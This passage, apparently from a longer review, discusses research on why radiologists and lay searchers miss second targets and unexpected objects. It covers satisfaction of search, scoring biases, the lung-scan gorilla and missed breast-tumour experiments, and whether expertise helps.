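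The labels still show how many misses could have been due to satisfaction of search, and they can indicate where a second look is worthwhile. Banaste and colleagues reported that many of their patients benefited from a second reading of the whole-body scan, a useful finding whatever caused the original errors. But a label can't show that the other injury caused the miss. It also can't distinguish search errors from recognition and decision errors, unless the hospital also recorded the reader's eye movements or doubts.

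A better audit would start with all fractures of a given kind, both found and missed. It would compare the miss rate when the fracture was the only injury with the rate when the patient had another injury, among patients who were about equally ill and whose scans were read under similar conditions. The difference between these rates would estimate the effect much better than a count of missed fractures in patients who had other injuries.

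Even this comparison could be misleading, because records include only the misses that somebody later discovered. Patients with several injuries tend to stay in hospital longer and have more follow-up scans, so doctors are more likely to discover what the first reader missed. A patient sent home with a sprained wrist and a cracked elbow may recover without anyone finding the crack. The audit would overstate the difference between patients with one injury and patients with several, unless all of them had the same follow-up.

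## Laboratory searches with two targets

Hospital records rarely show why a doctor missed a second abnormality. Experiments with radiologists show more, but radiologists have little time to spare, and researchers have to use whatever abnormalities real patients had. Psychologists avoid both problems by testing people without medical training on images made for the experiment. They can choose where a target appears and how faint it is, or remove it. But a letter on a screen is much simpler than a tumour in a lung. These experiments can show that something can cause second misses, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

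### Four explanations

The oldest explanation for missed second targets is that people stop searching too soon after finding the first. If this is right, people who have found one target should spend less time on the rest of the image, and those who stop soonest should miss the most.

Perceptual set is the idea that finding one target makes a searcher look for similar ones. Someone who has just found a nodule, for example, would look for more round spots and overlook a broken rib. If so, people should miss second targets mainly when they differ from the first.

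Resource depletion means that finding the first target uses up attention or working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently using. Searchers may keep looking, but with less capacity to recognise what they see. They should do better if they no longer have to keep track of the first target, and worse if the second is hard to pick out.

The attentional template theory, which Adamo and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines these ideas. *Grabbing Your Attention*, a dissertation, presented an earlier version called the Flux Capacitor theory. According to the theory, practised searchers can keep their search template in long-term memory before a search, where it uses few mental resources. When they find a target, they bring that target into working memory, and it becomes the new template. It draws their attention to similar things and takes up capacity they need to recognise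 anything else. Both effects fade as they continue searching and drop the target from working memory.

Adamo and colleagues derived three predictions from this theory. Second misses should become gradually rarer as the two targets become more alike. They should become more common when the searcher commits more memory to the first target. The disadvantage for dissimilar targets should shrink as the search continues, so it is still large for someone who stops early. The theory thus accounts for a link between short searches and second misses without assuming that the searcher feels satisfied. Its proposers acknowledged that it was largely untested.

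### Letters on a screen

Psychologists took up the subject with Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*. Participants looked for the letter T among shapes resembling an L, on a cloudy background meant to resemble an X-ray. Each display contained zero, one or two Ts, some obvious and others faint. When there were two, people usually found the more obvious one first. The researchers compared how often people found a faint T when it was the only target and when there was also an obvious T.

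People without medical training missed more faint Ts when there was also an obvious one. Over ten experiments, Fleck and colleagues found that the effect depended on how often each kind of target appeared, on time and reward pressure, and on what people expected to find. The searchers spent about as long on displays with two targets as on displays with one, which, like the Iowa reading times, counts against early stopping. They also missed second targets when both Ts were faint, so a mismatch between an obvious and a faint target can't be the whole cause.

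In one eye-tracking experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, searchers usually kept looking at other letters after finding a target, but they had never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. On chest radiographs, by contrast, readers looked at most of the abnormalities they missed. The difference may arise because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas a T can be anywhere. It may also arise because a T is easier to recognise than a faint shadow on a lung when looked at directly.

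A searcher who never looked at a target did not necessarily stop early. People whose working memory is full take in less from the edges of their vision, so a T that would normally catch their eye may not. Comparisons between individuals give better evidence for early stopping. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff found in 2015 that people who searched for less time after finding a first target were more likely to miss another, even after allowing for their performance on a separate test of vigilance.

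### Taking the found target away

If the first target occupies the searcher's memory, removing it from the display should make the second easier to find. Cain and Mitroff (2013) tested this in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search* by deleting the first target, a T, as soon as the searcher found it. People missed fewer second targets than when the T stayed on the screen. Cain and Mitroff concluded that deleting the T freed memory for the rest of the search, because searchers no longer had to remember where it was.

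Removing the found target does more than free memory, though. An obvious T left on the screen can draw the eyes back and waste a few glances, even if the person's memory is perfectly free. A later experiment from the same group has a similar ambiguity. The experimenters ended the search as soon as a person found the first target, then showed the same display without that target a few displays later. People found the remaining target as often as they found single targets, so it was no harder to see than any other. But the second showing gave people a fresh search as well as a clear memory, and a fresh search would also prevent early stopping.

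Other experiments made the second target more demanding. When experimenters placed distracting letters close to a target, people found it just as often if it was the only target, but less often if they had already found another. People also missed the second target more often when the letters moved than when they stayed still. Both results fit resource depletion, because having less attention available would matter most when the next target needs a lot of it.

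The most specific evidence for depletion involves the attentional blink. When psychologists show a rapid stream of letters in one place, people tend to miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after another one, because they are still processing the first. In *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2013) found the same lapse when people moved their eyes freely around a display of Ts and Ls and happened to look at the second T within that interval after looking at the first. They called the blink "self-induced" because the searchers' own eye movements set the timing. In later work, people with longer attentional blinks also made more errors with second targets.

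The attentional blink can account for only some of the misses, because it lasts less than a third of a second and people often reach the second target much later. In the Iowa readings of chest films, for example, the average times for finding the nodule and the native abnormality were seven seconds apart. A blink just after the reader finds the nodule would not affect how she examines a rib five seconds later, unless she keeps the nodule in mind for much longer, as the attentional template theory supposes.

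### Similar and dissimilar targets

Two Ts differ only in shade and rotation, so they are a poor test of perceptual set. In *Examining perceptual and conceptual set biases in multiple-target visual search*, Biggs and colleagues (2015) used a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets. They compared identical pairs (such as two pistols), pairs of the same colour, and pairs from the same category (such as a gun and bullets). According to Adamo and colleagues, people missed fewer second targets when the two were alike in any of these ways, and fewest when they were identical. Some of the satisfaction of search effect remained even with identical targets.

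Comparisons of similar and dissimilar target pairs can confuse similarity with difficulty. Suppose pistols are easy to find and knives are hard. In a bag with one of each, the searcher will usually find the pistol first and have the knife left to find. In a bag with two pistols, the second target is also easy. She will therefore miss more second targets in the mixed bags even if finding the first target has no effect on her. A fair comparison must use the same second target after a similar first target and after a dissimilar one.

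Experiments with fractures don't support perceptual set either. If finding a subtle fracture prepares the reader to see other subtle fractures, it should do little harm to the search for the next one. But in the Iowa study of 2007, minor fractures harmed the search, while serious injuries, which look quite different, had no clear effect. The researchers didn't measure how alike the fractures looked, though, and two small breaks in different bones may have little in common apart from their size.

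The general idea that a found target becomes a template has better support. When people collect many targets of several kinds from one display, they tend to find several of the same kind in a row before switching to another. Adamo and colleagues regard these runs as a benefit of the same habit that causes people to miss second targets.

### How the scoring exaggerated the effect

Many of these results are based only on trials in which people found the obvious target first, which was psychologists' usual method from about 2013. As the opening section showed, this can make the obvious target seem to cause misses even when it doesn't.

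Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, worked out how large this false effect should be. Let h be the share of faint targets that people find when there is no other target, and let s be the share of trials with both targets found in which the obvious one came first. If the two targets don't affect each other, the rate at which people find the faint target after the obvious one will be

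expected rate = (h × s) / (h × s + 1 − h).

The rate at which people find the obvious target cancels out, because it multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator. The formula equals h only if the obvious target always comes first. The false effect grows as the order becomes less predictable and as the faint target becomes harder to find. With h at 65%, the expected rate is about 60% if the obvious target comes first four times in five, and 48% if it comes first half the time.

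Becker and colleagues then applied their correction to two experiments of their own, in which 59 students looked for Ts and Os. With the usual scoring, both experiments showed a significant loss for both letters. After the correction, no loss remained, and the results were at least 4.5 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

They also reanalysed an experiment with 30 searchers in which Adamo and three co-authors had tried a different solution to the problem in 2019. For every display with two targets, Adamo's team had included matching displays with only one of them, and compared results for the second target with results for its exact copy shown alone. The table gives the size of the effect in that experiment under four scoring methods. Cohen's d is the average drop divided by how much the drop varies from person to person.

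| Method | Trials with two targets that it counts | Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and colleagues, 2010 | Obvious target found, in either order | All single faint targets | 0.93 |
| Usual method from about 2013 | Obvious target found first | All single faint targets | 1.63 |
| Matched displays, 2019 | Obvious target found first | The same faint targets shown alone | 1.50 |
| Becker and colleagues, 2020 | Obvious target found first | Rate expected if the targets don't interfere | 0.95 |

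Matching the displays removed little of the bias because the layout of a display explains only a little of what makes a target easy to find on a given occasion. When both Ts were present, people found the faint T first in about 28% of the layouts. When the same layouts were shown with one T at a time, people found the faint T faster than the obvious one in about 29%. If the layout decided which T was easier, these would be the same layouts, but only 12% of layouts were in both groups, not far above the 8% expected by chance. Where the searcher looked first and how alert she was at that moment must have mattered more.

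The original method of 2010 gives almost the same answer as the correction because the bias comes only from selecting trials by the order in which the searcher found the targets, not by whether she found the obvious one. Suppose she finds 60% of faint targets and 85% of obvious ones, and finding one does not affect finding the other. In 100 displays with both, she misses the obvious target in 15. Dropping those removes nine faint targets that she found and six that she missed. She found 51 of the remaining 85, which is still 60%.

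In the 1994 Iowa experiment with imaginary trauma patients, the loss was significant only after the researchers left out the 15% of cases in which readers had missed the added fracture. Becker and colleagues suspect that this selection created the loss. The example above shows that it would not have done so if the researchers selected only by whether readers reported the fracture, regardless of order. Still, the analysis of all cases found no significant effect.

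Tests that remove the found target should be among the least affected. The experimenter deletes the target only after the searcher has found it, so deletion can't influence which target is found first, and the same kinds of trial drop out of both conditions. Comparisons between different groups of people are less secure. *Great expectations* gave two groups instructions that set different expectations, and the groups found both targets in a display about equally often (56% and 53% of the time). The measured effect still differed significantly between them, because it also depends on how well each group finds single targets. A group that is better at finding them can therefore seem more prone to second misses.

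### Simulated mammograms

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, tested the attentional template theory with images closer to medical ones. They used software to simulate breast tissue and inserted up to two lesions, which could be masses or calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Each image with two lesions had two copies, each with one lesion removed. The searchers were 34 residents, fellows and radiologists with breast imaging experience, recruited at a radiology conference, and 42 students with none.

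People found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in the image, but only 29.6% of second lesions. This 22.6-point drop is more than twice the drop for faint faces in the forest experiment, and it was about the same in both groups. But the researchers measured it with the matched-image method, which removed less than half of the bias in the letter experiment.

As a rough calculation, suppose a searcher has a 52.2% chance of finding each of two lesions, and finding one has no effect on the other. She will find both in 27% of images and exactly one in 50%. So she will find a second lesion in 35% of the images where she finds at least one (27 out of 77). The observed rate of 29.6% would then be a loss of about six points. This assumes that chance alone decides which lesions she finds. If some images are consistently easier than others, or some searchers consistently better, the expected rate will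 be higher and the real loss larger. The true loss is probably between six and 23 points.

The results gave the template theory mixed support. Students found 36.7% of second lesions that were of the same type as the first and 18.9% of those that were different, as the theory predicts. Experienced readers found both kinds at nearly the same rate (29.4% and 29.8%). Both groups took longer to get from the first lesion to one of a different type than to one of the same type (5.7 against 3.9 seconds for experienced readers, 10.8 against 5.8 for students). The researchers suggest that experienced readers switch templates more quickly because they know that masses and calcifications can occur together. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

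It is also doubtful that the task measured skill at reading mammograms. Experienced readers were faster than students but found no more lesions, and they clicked on at least one spot without a lesion in 56% of images. All the masses were identical, as were all the calcifications, so students could learn exactly what to look for in a few practice trials. Participants could not zoom in or change the contrast. Experienced readers may have had little chance to use what they had learned from years of practice on varied cancers.

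### Faces in the forest

The forest experiment by Hollingworth and colleagues used both safeguards, with matched copies of each scene and Becker's correction. The researchers also wanted searchers to be unsure whether they had finished. Someone looking for a T can check the letters one by one, but a forest or a breast X-ray has no list of items to check. The researchers therefore made the faces 40% opaque with blurred edges, and used software to place the faint ones where the face and the foliage were most alike.

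Each searcher had 30 minutes to search all 60 scenes, 12 of which had two faces. When she found a face, she clicked on it, rated her confidence and said whether it looked happy or angry. She then resumed searching and clicked on a red cross when she thought she was done.

As the opening section reported, the 60 lay searchers found 58.3% of the faint faces when these were alone. The correction can be worked out from this figure and the order in which they found the faces. People found both faces with the obvious one first in 41.1% of two-face scenes, and with the faint one first in 5.6%, so the obvious face came first in 88% of the scenes where they found both. The expected rate is therefore

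(0.583 × 0.88) / (0.583 × 0.88 + 0.417) = 0.513 / 0.930, or about 55%.

This agrees with the researchers' own figure, which they calculated separately for each person. About three of the 12 percentage points between 58.3% and the observed 46.2% thus came from the scoring, and the other nine were a real loss (P = .003).

Hollingworth and colleagues then measured how long people searched, leaving out the time they spent clicking and answering questions. Finding an obvious face shortened the search by nearly four seconds. People who missed the faint face searched for 12.8 seconds in total when an obvious face was also there, and for 16.5 seconds when the faint face was alone and they found nothing.

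The difference appears only after subtracting the time people spent on the questions. With that time included, people spent 16.9 seconds on the scene in both cases, the same pattern that led the Iowa group to doubt early stopping in 1991. Hollingworth and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the effect because they counted the time readers spent on the first target as search time. That is reasonable, but the scene stayed on the screen during the questions. If people kept scanning the trees while they answered, the subtraction removed some real searching, and the true difference is smaller than four seconds.

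The radiologists' results are harder to explain in this way. Because of a programming error, the researchers could not subtract the time spent on questions, so they compared the total time on each scene. The radiologists still left a scene after 21.2 seconds when they had found the obvious face and missed the faint one, compared with 31.9 seconds when they missed a faint face that was alone. Subtracting the time spent on questions would widen this gap.

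| Scene and outcome | Lay searchers, search time only | Lay searchers, whole time | Radiologists, whole time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No face | 17.2 s | 17.5 s | 28.3 s |
| Faint face only, missed | 16.5 s | 16.9 s | 31.9 s |
| Obvious face only, found | 11.4 s | 15.4 s | 21.4 s |
| Both faces, only the obvious one found | 12.8 s | 16.9 s | 21.2 s |

Searchers kept looking after finding a target. In scenes with only an obvious face, lay searchers found it after about three seconds and went on looking for another face for more than eight seconds, but they gave up sooner than people who had found nothing.

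Individual differences suggest that this mattered. The researchers measured how long each lay searcher kept searching, on average, after finding an obvious face that was alone in its scene. These averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer in these scenes also found more of the faint faces in the two-face scenes, which were separate trials (r = 0.54). Diligent people may simply find more faces of every kind, so a better test is how much each person's detection rate for faint faces fell when an obvious face was also present. This loss was smaller for people who searched longer (r = −0.32, P = .014).

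A correlation of −0.32 means that search time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the loss between people. The real link may be stronger, because each person's loss was the difference between two rates from only 12 scenes each, so it was noisy. But Hollingworth and colleagues did not control how long people searched, so those who stopped early may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning some searchers to spend at least 20 seconds on every scene would be a more direct test. If early stopping causes the loss, most of it should disappear in that group.

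Early stopping is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lay searchers who found a lone faint face took 7.6 seconds on average, whereas they typically ended a search with an obvious face in it after 12.8 seconds. Cutting the search by four seconds would mainly lose faces that take a long time to find. Hollingworth and colleagues claim only that early stopping contributes substantially, and they don't rule out perceptual set or depletion. They did not preregister their analysis plan.

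The 18 radiologists still showed a larger loss than lay searchers after the correction, 19 points (66.3% expected, 47.4% observed) against nine. But each radiologist saw only six scenes of each kind, so the uncorrected drop was about one face per person. The researchers had calculated that they would need 40 people for a reliable test. They recruited the radiologists, nine of whom were still in training, from visitors to a congress in Vienna.

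Time pressure may also have affected the two groups differently. Both had an average of 30 seconds per scene. Lay searchers used 18.6 seconds and had no need to hurry, but the radiologists used 26.9, so extra time on one scene left less for the others. Radiologists in a hospital with a long queue of scans face similar pressure, which makes the experiment more realistic, but the pressure may also have made the loss larger than it would be for a radiologist working at her own pace.

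The experiment shows that psychologists dismissed early stopping too quickly, based on searches for letters on a screen. Hollingworth and colleagues suggest that their task revealed early stopping because the faces blended into the background, the faint ones were very hard to see, the searches were long and tiring, time was limited and few scenes contained two faces. Most of those conditions are also common in radiology, but nobody has yet repeated the test with medical images.

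### Rare second targets

Of the conditions on this list, the Iowa researchers have tested only the scarcity of two-face scenes separately. *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the task and varied how often a scene contained two faces, with a different group of lay people for each frequency. The researchers predicted that people who rarely encountered a second face would stop searching sooner and miss more of the faint ones. The loss was larger when two-face scenes were rarer. The conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

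Stothart and Brockmole reached a similar result in 2019 by sometimes asking searchers who had found one target whether they expected another. Those who did searched longer, and those who did not were more likely to miss a second target. Expectation may also explain some of the disagreement between laboratories. The effect vanished after the correction in Becker's two experiments, where half of the displays in one and a third in the other contained two targets, compared with a fifth of the forest scenes. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this is only a possibility.

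Stopping early can be sensible when second targets are rare. Suppose ten more seconds of searching would reveal a remaining target three times out of ten. The extra search would find a second target in 15% of images if half of them contain one, but in only 1.5% if one in 20 does. In the second case, a searcher with many images to read may do more good by moving on to the next. Whether she should depends on how much harm a miss does, and a 1.5% chance of finding a second tumour may well justify another ten seconds.

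Early stopping that comes from expecting only one target is also easier to correct than a lack of attention would be. A radiologist who stops because second abnormalities are rare could keep searching if she knew which patients are likely to have one. A grader who assumes that a report contains at most one serious mistake could do the same if he knew which reports are likely to contain more. Knowing the odds would help the radiologist much less if finding the first abnormality had left her unable to recognise the second when she looked at it.

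## A gorilla and a breast tumour in lung scans

In the experiments described so far, searchers knew what they were looking for. In two experiments with lung scans, most radiologists missed something that nobody had told them to look for, although it was far bigger than anything they were searching for.

### The gorilla

Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. Each scan contained about ten. In the last scan the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, a reference to the basketball video. The gorilla measured 29 by 50 millimetres, 48 times the size of an average nodule, and faded in and out over five of the scan's 239 slices as the viewer scrolled. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, and neither did any of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task.

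After the last scan, the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions, so that a radiologist who had seen the gorilla but thought it too silly to mention could still say so. Because the questions came afterwards, it is hard to rule out that some radiologists saw the gorilla and forgot it, though this seems unlikely for something so odd. Even then, a radiologist who forgot a tumour within a minute would also leave it out of her report.

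*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and that an eye tracker recorded 12 of them looking directly at it. The gorilla was close to a nodule, so some of the 12 may have been examining the nodule. Even so, the result resembles the misses on chest radiographs, where readers looked for several seconds at abnormalities that they failed to report.

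The gorilla was probably easier to miss because it looked unlike the nodules the radiologists were searching for. With the usual settings for viewing lungs, nodules are small bright spots, while the gorilla was a large dark shape. Someone looking for bright spots has good reason to disregard dark areas, which make up most of a healthy lung.

A gorilla in a lung scan is not a sign of disease, and radiologists don't have to report one in their ordinary work. Their years of training might still make them good at noticing disease wherever it appears, in which case the gorilla result would be weak evidence about missed tumours.

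### The breast tumour

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The invisible breast cancer* with a real patient's chest CT. The scan showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass and lymphadenopathy, swollen lymph nodes that can be a sign that cancer has spread. The mass appeared on 17 of the 66 slices. At its widest point, it was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. The researchers chose this case because they thought both abnormalities would be obvious to any radiologist who was looking for them.

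Fifty radiologists, 26 of them still in training, read a practice scan and then six more, always ending with this one. The researchers told them to click on every nodule at least 3 millimetres wide, but didn't mention other abnormalities or give any information about the patients. After the last scan, each radiologist answered four yes-or-no questions. The first two were whether this scan had seemed different and whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings. The other two were about signs of breast cancer and of swollen lymph nodes.

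Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists missed the breast mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. The true number of misses may be slightly higher, because two of the 17 who reported signs of breast cancer had just said that they noticed no other relevant findings. Williams and colleagues suspect that a few people said yes because the question suggested it.

To check that the abnormalities were easy to see, the researchers then recruited 30 other radiologists. These radiologists viewed the same scan and a normal one online, and ticked what they saw on a list of lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, and no major findings.

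| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50 | 30 |
| Scans | Seven, with the patient's scan last | Two, in either order |
| Task | Click on every lung nodule | Tick abnormalities on a list |
| Missed the breast mass | 33 (66%) | 1 (3%) |
| Missed the swollen lymph nodes | 15 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

Nobody ticked a breast mass or swollen lymph nodes for the normal scan, so the list did not lead people to report either at random. It may have prompted other false alarms. Fourteen of the 30 ticked pneumonia for the patient with the breast mass, and Williams and colleagues don't say whether that patient had pneumonia.

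The second study shows that radiologists could see the tumour when asked about it. It is harder to tell why so many missed it in the first study, because the two studies differed in more than the mention of a breast mass. Clicking on every nodule is much more work than ticking a box to say that there are some, and a demanding task can itself make people miss things. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons watched a video of an operation. Of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of each group noticed a stray suture in the centre.

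A third group, asked to click on every nodule and also report anything else important, would have helped because that task is closer to hospital practice. Hults and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, tried something similar in 2022. They told one group of radiologists that the patients were liver donors and another that they were kidney donors, and asked both to report anything of concern in scans of the abdomen. The radiologists searched the organ mentioned to them more thoroughly than the other organ, but did not find significantly more abnormalities in it. Overall, they found only 44% of the abnormalities. A hint about the purpose of a scan may therefore do much less harm than a task that covers only one kind of finding, although the groups were small.

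Hospital readings offer a rougher comparison. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients who all had a particular kind of brain lesion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Because every patient had a lesion, the study could not measure how many false alarms the instruction would cause in healthy people.

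### Where the radiologists looked for nodules

The breast mass was larger than the lymph nodes, yet the radiologists missed it more often (P = .001). Williams and colleagues suggest that this was because the lymph nodes were inside the chest wall and the mass was outside it, where there is no lung and so no reason to look for lung nodules.

The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Radiologists who missed the mass looked at it for 0.5 seconds on average, against 2.3 seconds for those who noticed it. This difference is not strong evidence by itself, because times varied widely and anyone who notices a tumour will look at it for longer. But both groups looked at less than half of the image, and half a second is close to the minimum that Kundel's group thought a reader needs to recognise an abnormality. Many of the tumour misses were probably search errors, unlike most of the gorilla misses.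 A routine that included a look outside the lungs might therefore have caught the tumour, but it would do little to help radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

The proportion who missed the tumour is also specific to this experiment. The radiologists read a single critical case on a laptop, using only the display settings for lungs. In a hospital they would normally also view the scan with settings for soft tissue, which should make a breast mass easier to recognise. They had searched several scans in a row for nodules only, and they knew that no patient's treatment depended on these scans. However, Williams and colleagues chose a large and obvious mass, and they expect that radiologists would miss subtler ones more often.

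Williams and colleagues think the result matters for malpractice cases, in which courts ask whether a doctor met the standard of care. If most radiologists miss a large cancer while searching for something else, they argue, the standard should take account of the reason for the scan and the instructions the reader received. They don't recommend withholding information about patients. Earlier research shows that a patient's history helps readers find abnormalities related to it.

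### What counts as inattentional blindness

Williams and colleagues classed the misses as inattentional blindness, based on criteria from Mack and Rock. The criteria require that most people miss a fully visible object, that they can identify it when asked about it directly, and that they miss it more often when attending to another task. Only the breast mass meets the first criterion, because 35 of the 50 radiologists noticed the swollen lymph nodes.

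The three conditions of Hults and colleagues, which the opening section listed briefly, are stricter:

- The object must be entirely unexpected. If an experiment includes several such objects, the researchers must report how many people noticed the first one they came across, because anyone who has noticed one will be on the lookout for more.
- People must be able to do the main task without noticing the object. If a radiologist has to look for fractures and report anything else unusual, every abnormality is part of her task.
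- The researchers must establish directly whether each person noticed the object, either by asking or by recording an action that leaves no doubt. An eye movement towards the object isn't enough.

The gorilla experiment meets all three criteria. The gorilla was a single object in the last scan, it had nothing to do with nodules, and the researchers asked about it. However, Hults and colleagues criticise Drew and colleagues for not specifying which answers to their three questions counted as noticing it.

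The first breast study meets the second and third conditions. The radiologists could click on nodules without attending to the breast, and they answered a direct question about each abnormality. It is less clear that the abnormalities were entirely unexpected. Tumours do turn up in scans taken for other reasons, so radiologists may keep some attention free for them whatever their instructions. The scan also showed swollen lymph nodes as well as the breast tumour, and a radiologist who noticed the nodes might well have started to look for a cancer that could explain them.

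The published totals don't show how many radiologists missed both abnormalities. Only 15 of the 50 missed the lymph nodes, so at most 15 (30%) missed both, and possibly none did. The 66% who missed the tumour were reading a scan that also contained swollen lymph nodes, and the share might have been different if the tumour had been the only surprise. It could have been higher without the nodes to prompt a search for cancer, or lower if some readers stopped looking once they had found the nodes.

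The second breast study does not test inattentional blindness, because the radiologists knew from the list that there might be a breast mass. Hults and colleagues left it out of their review for this reason.

The first condition, that the object be unexpected, is hard to meet in a realistic test. Radiologists do not expect a gorilla at all because it never occurs in real scans, but they know that a tumour might. Hults and colleagues suspect that many missed incidental findings in medicine are failures of divided attention, in which the doctor is half looking for the object and still misses it.

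### Eleven nodules in the same scan

The patient with the breast tumour also had 11 lung nodules. The radiologists were finding and clicking on these, so satisfaction of search may have contributed to their missing the tumour. It may also have contributed to their missing the gorilla, because that scan contained nodules too.

Williams and colleagues give two reasons for distinguishing their result from satisfaction of search. Their radiologists missed something outside the task rather than another known target. Early stopping also can't be the cause, because radiologists who missed the abnormalities took about as long and looked at about as much of the image as those who noticed them.

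The argument from time is weaker than it seems. Radiologists who noticed the mass spent an average of 145 seconds on the scan, and those who missed it spent 122. Those who noticed the lymph nodes averaged 140 seconds, and those who missed them averaged 106. Williams and colleagues state the reverse for the nodes in their text, but their table shows that the people who noticed them took longer.

The researchers judged such differences by Bayes factors, which here are the number of times more probable the data are if there is no difference than if there is one. They treated anything between a third and three as too weak to support a conclusion. The factors for viewing time were 1.47 for the mass and 0.66 for the lymph nodes, so the data cannot rule out early stopping. The data also do not show that it happened, because a radiologist who spots a tumour will spend time examining it.

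The radiologists who noticed the mass had found 59.7% of the nodules, compared with 57.7% for those who missed it. There was therefore no sign that clicking on nodules used up attention, which might have made the radiologists who found the most nodules miss the mass more often. But careful readers may find more of everything, which could hide such an effect.

Researchers could answer the question directly with the Iowa method. They would digitally remove the 11 nodules from a copy of the scan, then ask one group of radiologists to search the copy for nodules and another to search the original. Any difference in how often the two groups missed the breast mass would show how much satisfaction of search had contributed.

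### Does experience help?

Experience could make a reader better or worse at noticing the unexpected. An experienced reader finds the main task easier and may have attention to spare for surprises. But she has also learned which parts of an image don't matter, so she may be less likely than a beginner to notice something strange there.

In the breast study, years of experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who noticed the mass had finished medical school 12.8 years earlier on average, and those who missed it 12.1 years earlier. The Bayes factor was 3.35, which just passes the researchers' threshold for moderate evidence of no difference. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others.

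Radiologists who noticed the mass were reading an average of 55 chest scans a week, and those who missed it were reading 33. For the lymph nodes, the averages were 47 and 24. Individual workloads varied so much that neither difference was reliable. Everyone in the study had some training in radiology, so the study can't show whether radiologists notice more than other people.

The gorilla experiment compared radiologists with lay people, but only four of the 49 participants noticed the gorilla, all of them radiologists. If the two groups had been equally likely to notice it, all four would still have been radiologists about one time in 20. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that expertise protected the radiologists, a claim later authors sometimes repeat.

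*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons from ten articles, covering 1,153 people. On average, 56% of the more experienced people missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of the less experienced. The odds of noticing it (the number who noticed divided by the number who missed) were 1.33 times as high for the more experienced group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with no benefit from experience or a slight disadvantage.

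Results also varied widely between studies. Ekelund and colleagues calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall between 0.26 and 6.76. If 38% of beginners noticed an object, that range would mean that between about 14% and 81% of experts would notice it. The table gives some of the individual comparisons and two from a later experiment with fingerprint analysts.

| People compared | Unexpected object | More experienced who noticed | Less experienced who noticed |
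|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists and lay people | Gorilla in a lung scan | 4 of 24 (17%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Basketball players and students | Gorilla in the basketball video | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Police officers and trainees | Gun on a dashboard | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Resuscitation experts and people with basic or no training | Disconnected oxygen supply | 13 of 43 (30%) | 11 of 56 (20%) |
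| Infantry who monitor security cameras and members of the public | Woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 17 of 43 (40%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Anaesthetists and medical students | Patient's head moving during surgery | 13 of 31 (42%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Fingerprint analysts and novices | Small gorilla at the edge of a print | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Fingerprint analysts and novices | Large gorilla across the print | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

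Ekelund and colleagues tested whether experts notice unexpected things that are relevant to their field more often than things that aren't. They separated objects such as the gun from objects such as the gorilla and found no notable difference. Their division may be too coarse. A patient moving during an operation is relevant to an anaesthetist, but the anaesthetists noticed it half as often as the students. The video showed a simulated operation, and the researchers had given viewers a list of normal values for the heart and lungs. The anaesthetists may have concentrated on those readings, since 90% detected low blood pressure.

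The fingerprint experiment tested more directly what experts learn to ignore. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professional analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of fingerprints came from the same finger. The sixth pair contained a gorilla. For half of each group, it was a centimetre high and in a smudged or unremarkable area near the edge. For the other half, it covered nearly the whole print and was drawn by making the ridges look thicker, as they do when a finger presses harder.

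Analysts and novices did not differ reliably in noticing the small gorilla, but analysts were much less likely to notice the large one. The analysts did better at the actual task, with 93% of their decisions correct against 69% for novices, and they spent about twice as long on the pair with the gorilla, so they did not miss it through haste or lack of skill. Robson and Tangen attribute this to analysts learning to ignore differences in ridge thickness, because the same finger leaves thicker or thinner ridges from one touch to the next. Before collecting the data, they had proposed that experts might overlook a gorilla made of such variation, but they had also listed two competing predictions.

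Each comparison had only 20 people per group, and neither difference was significant when Robson and Tangen counted only those who mentioned the gorilla while comparing the prints and ignored answers to later questions. The analysts were also about 20 years older than the novices on average, and older people are more prone to inattentional blindness in some studies. However, age alone would not easily explain why the analysts did worse with the large gorilla but not with the small one.

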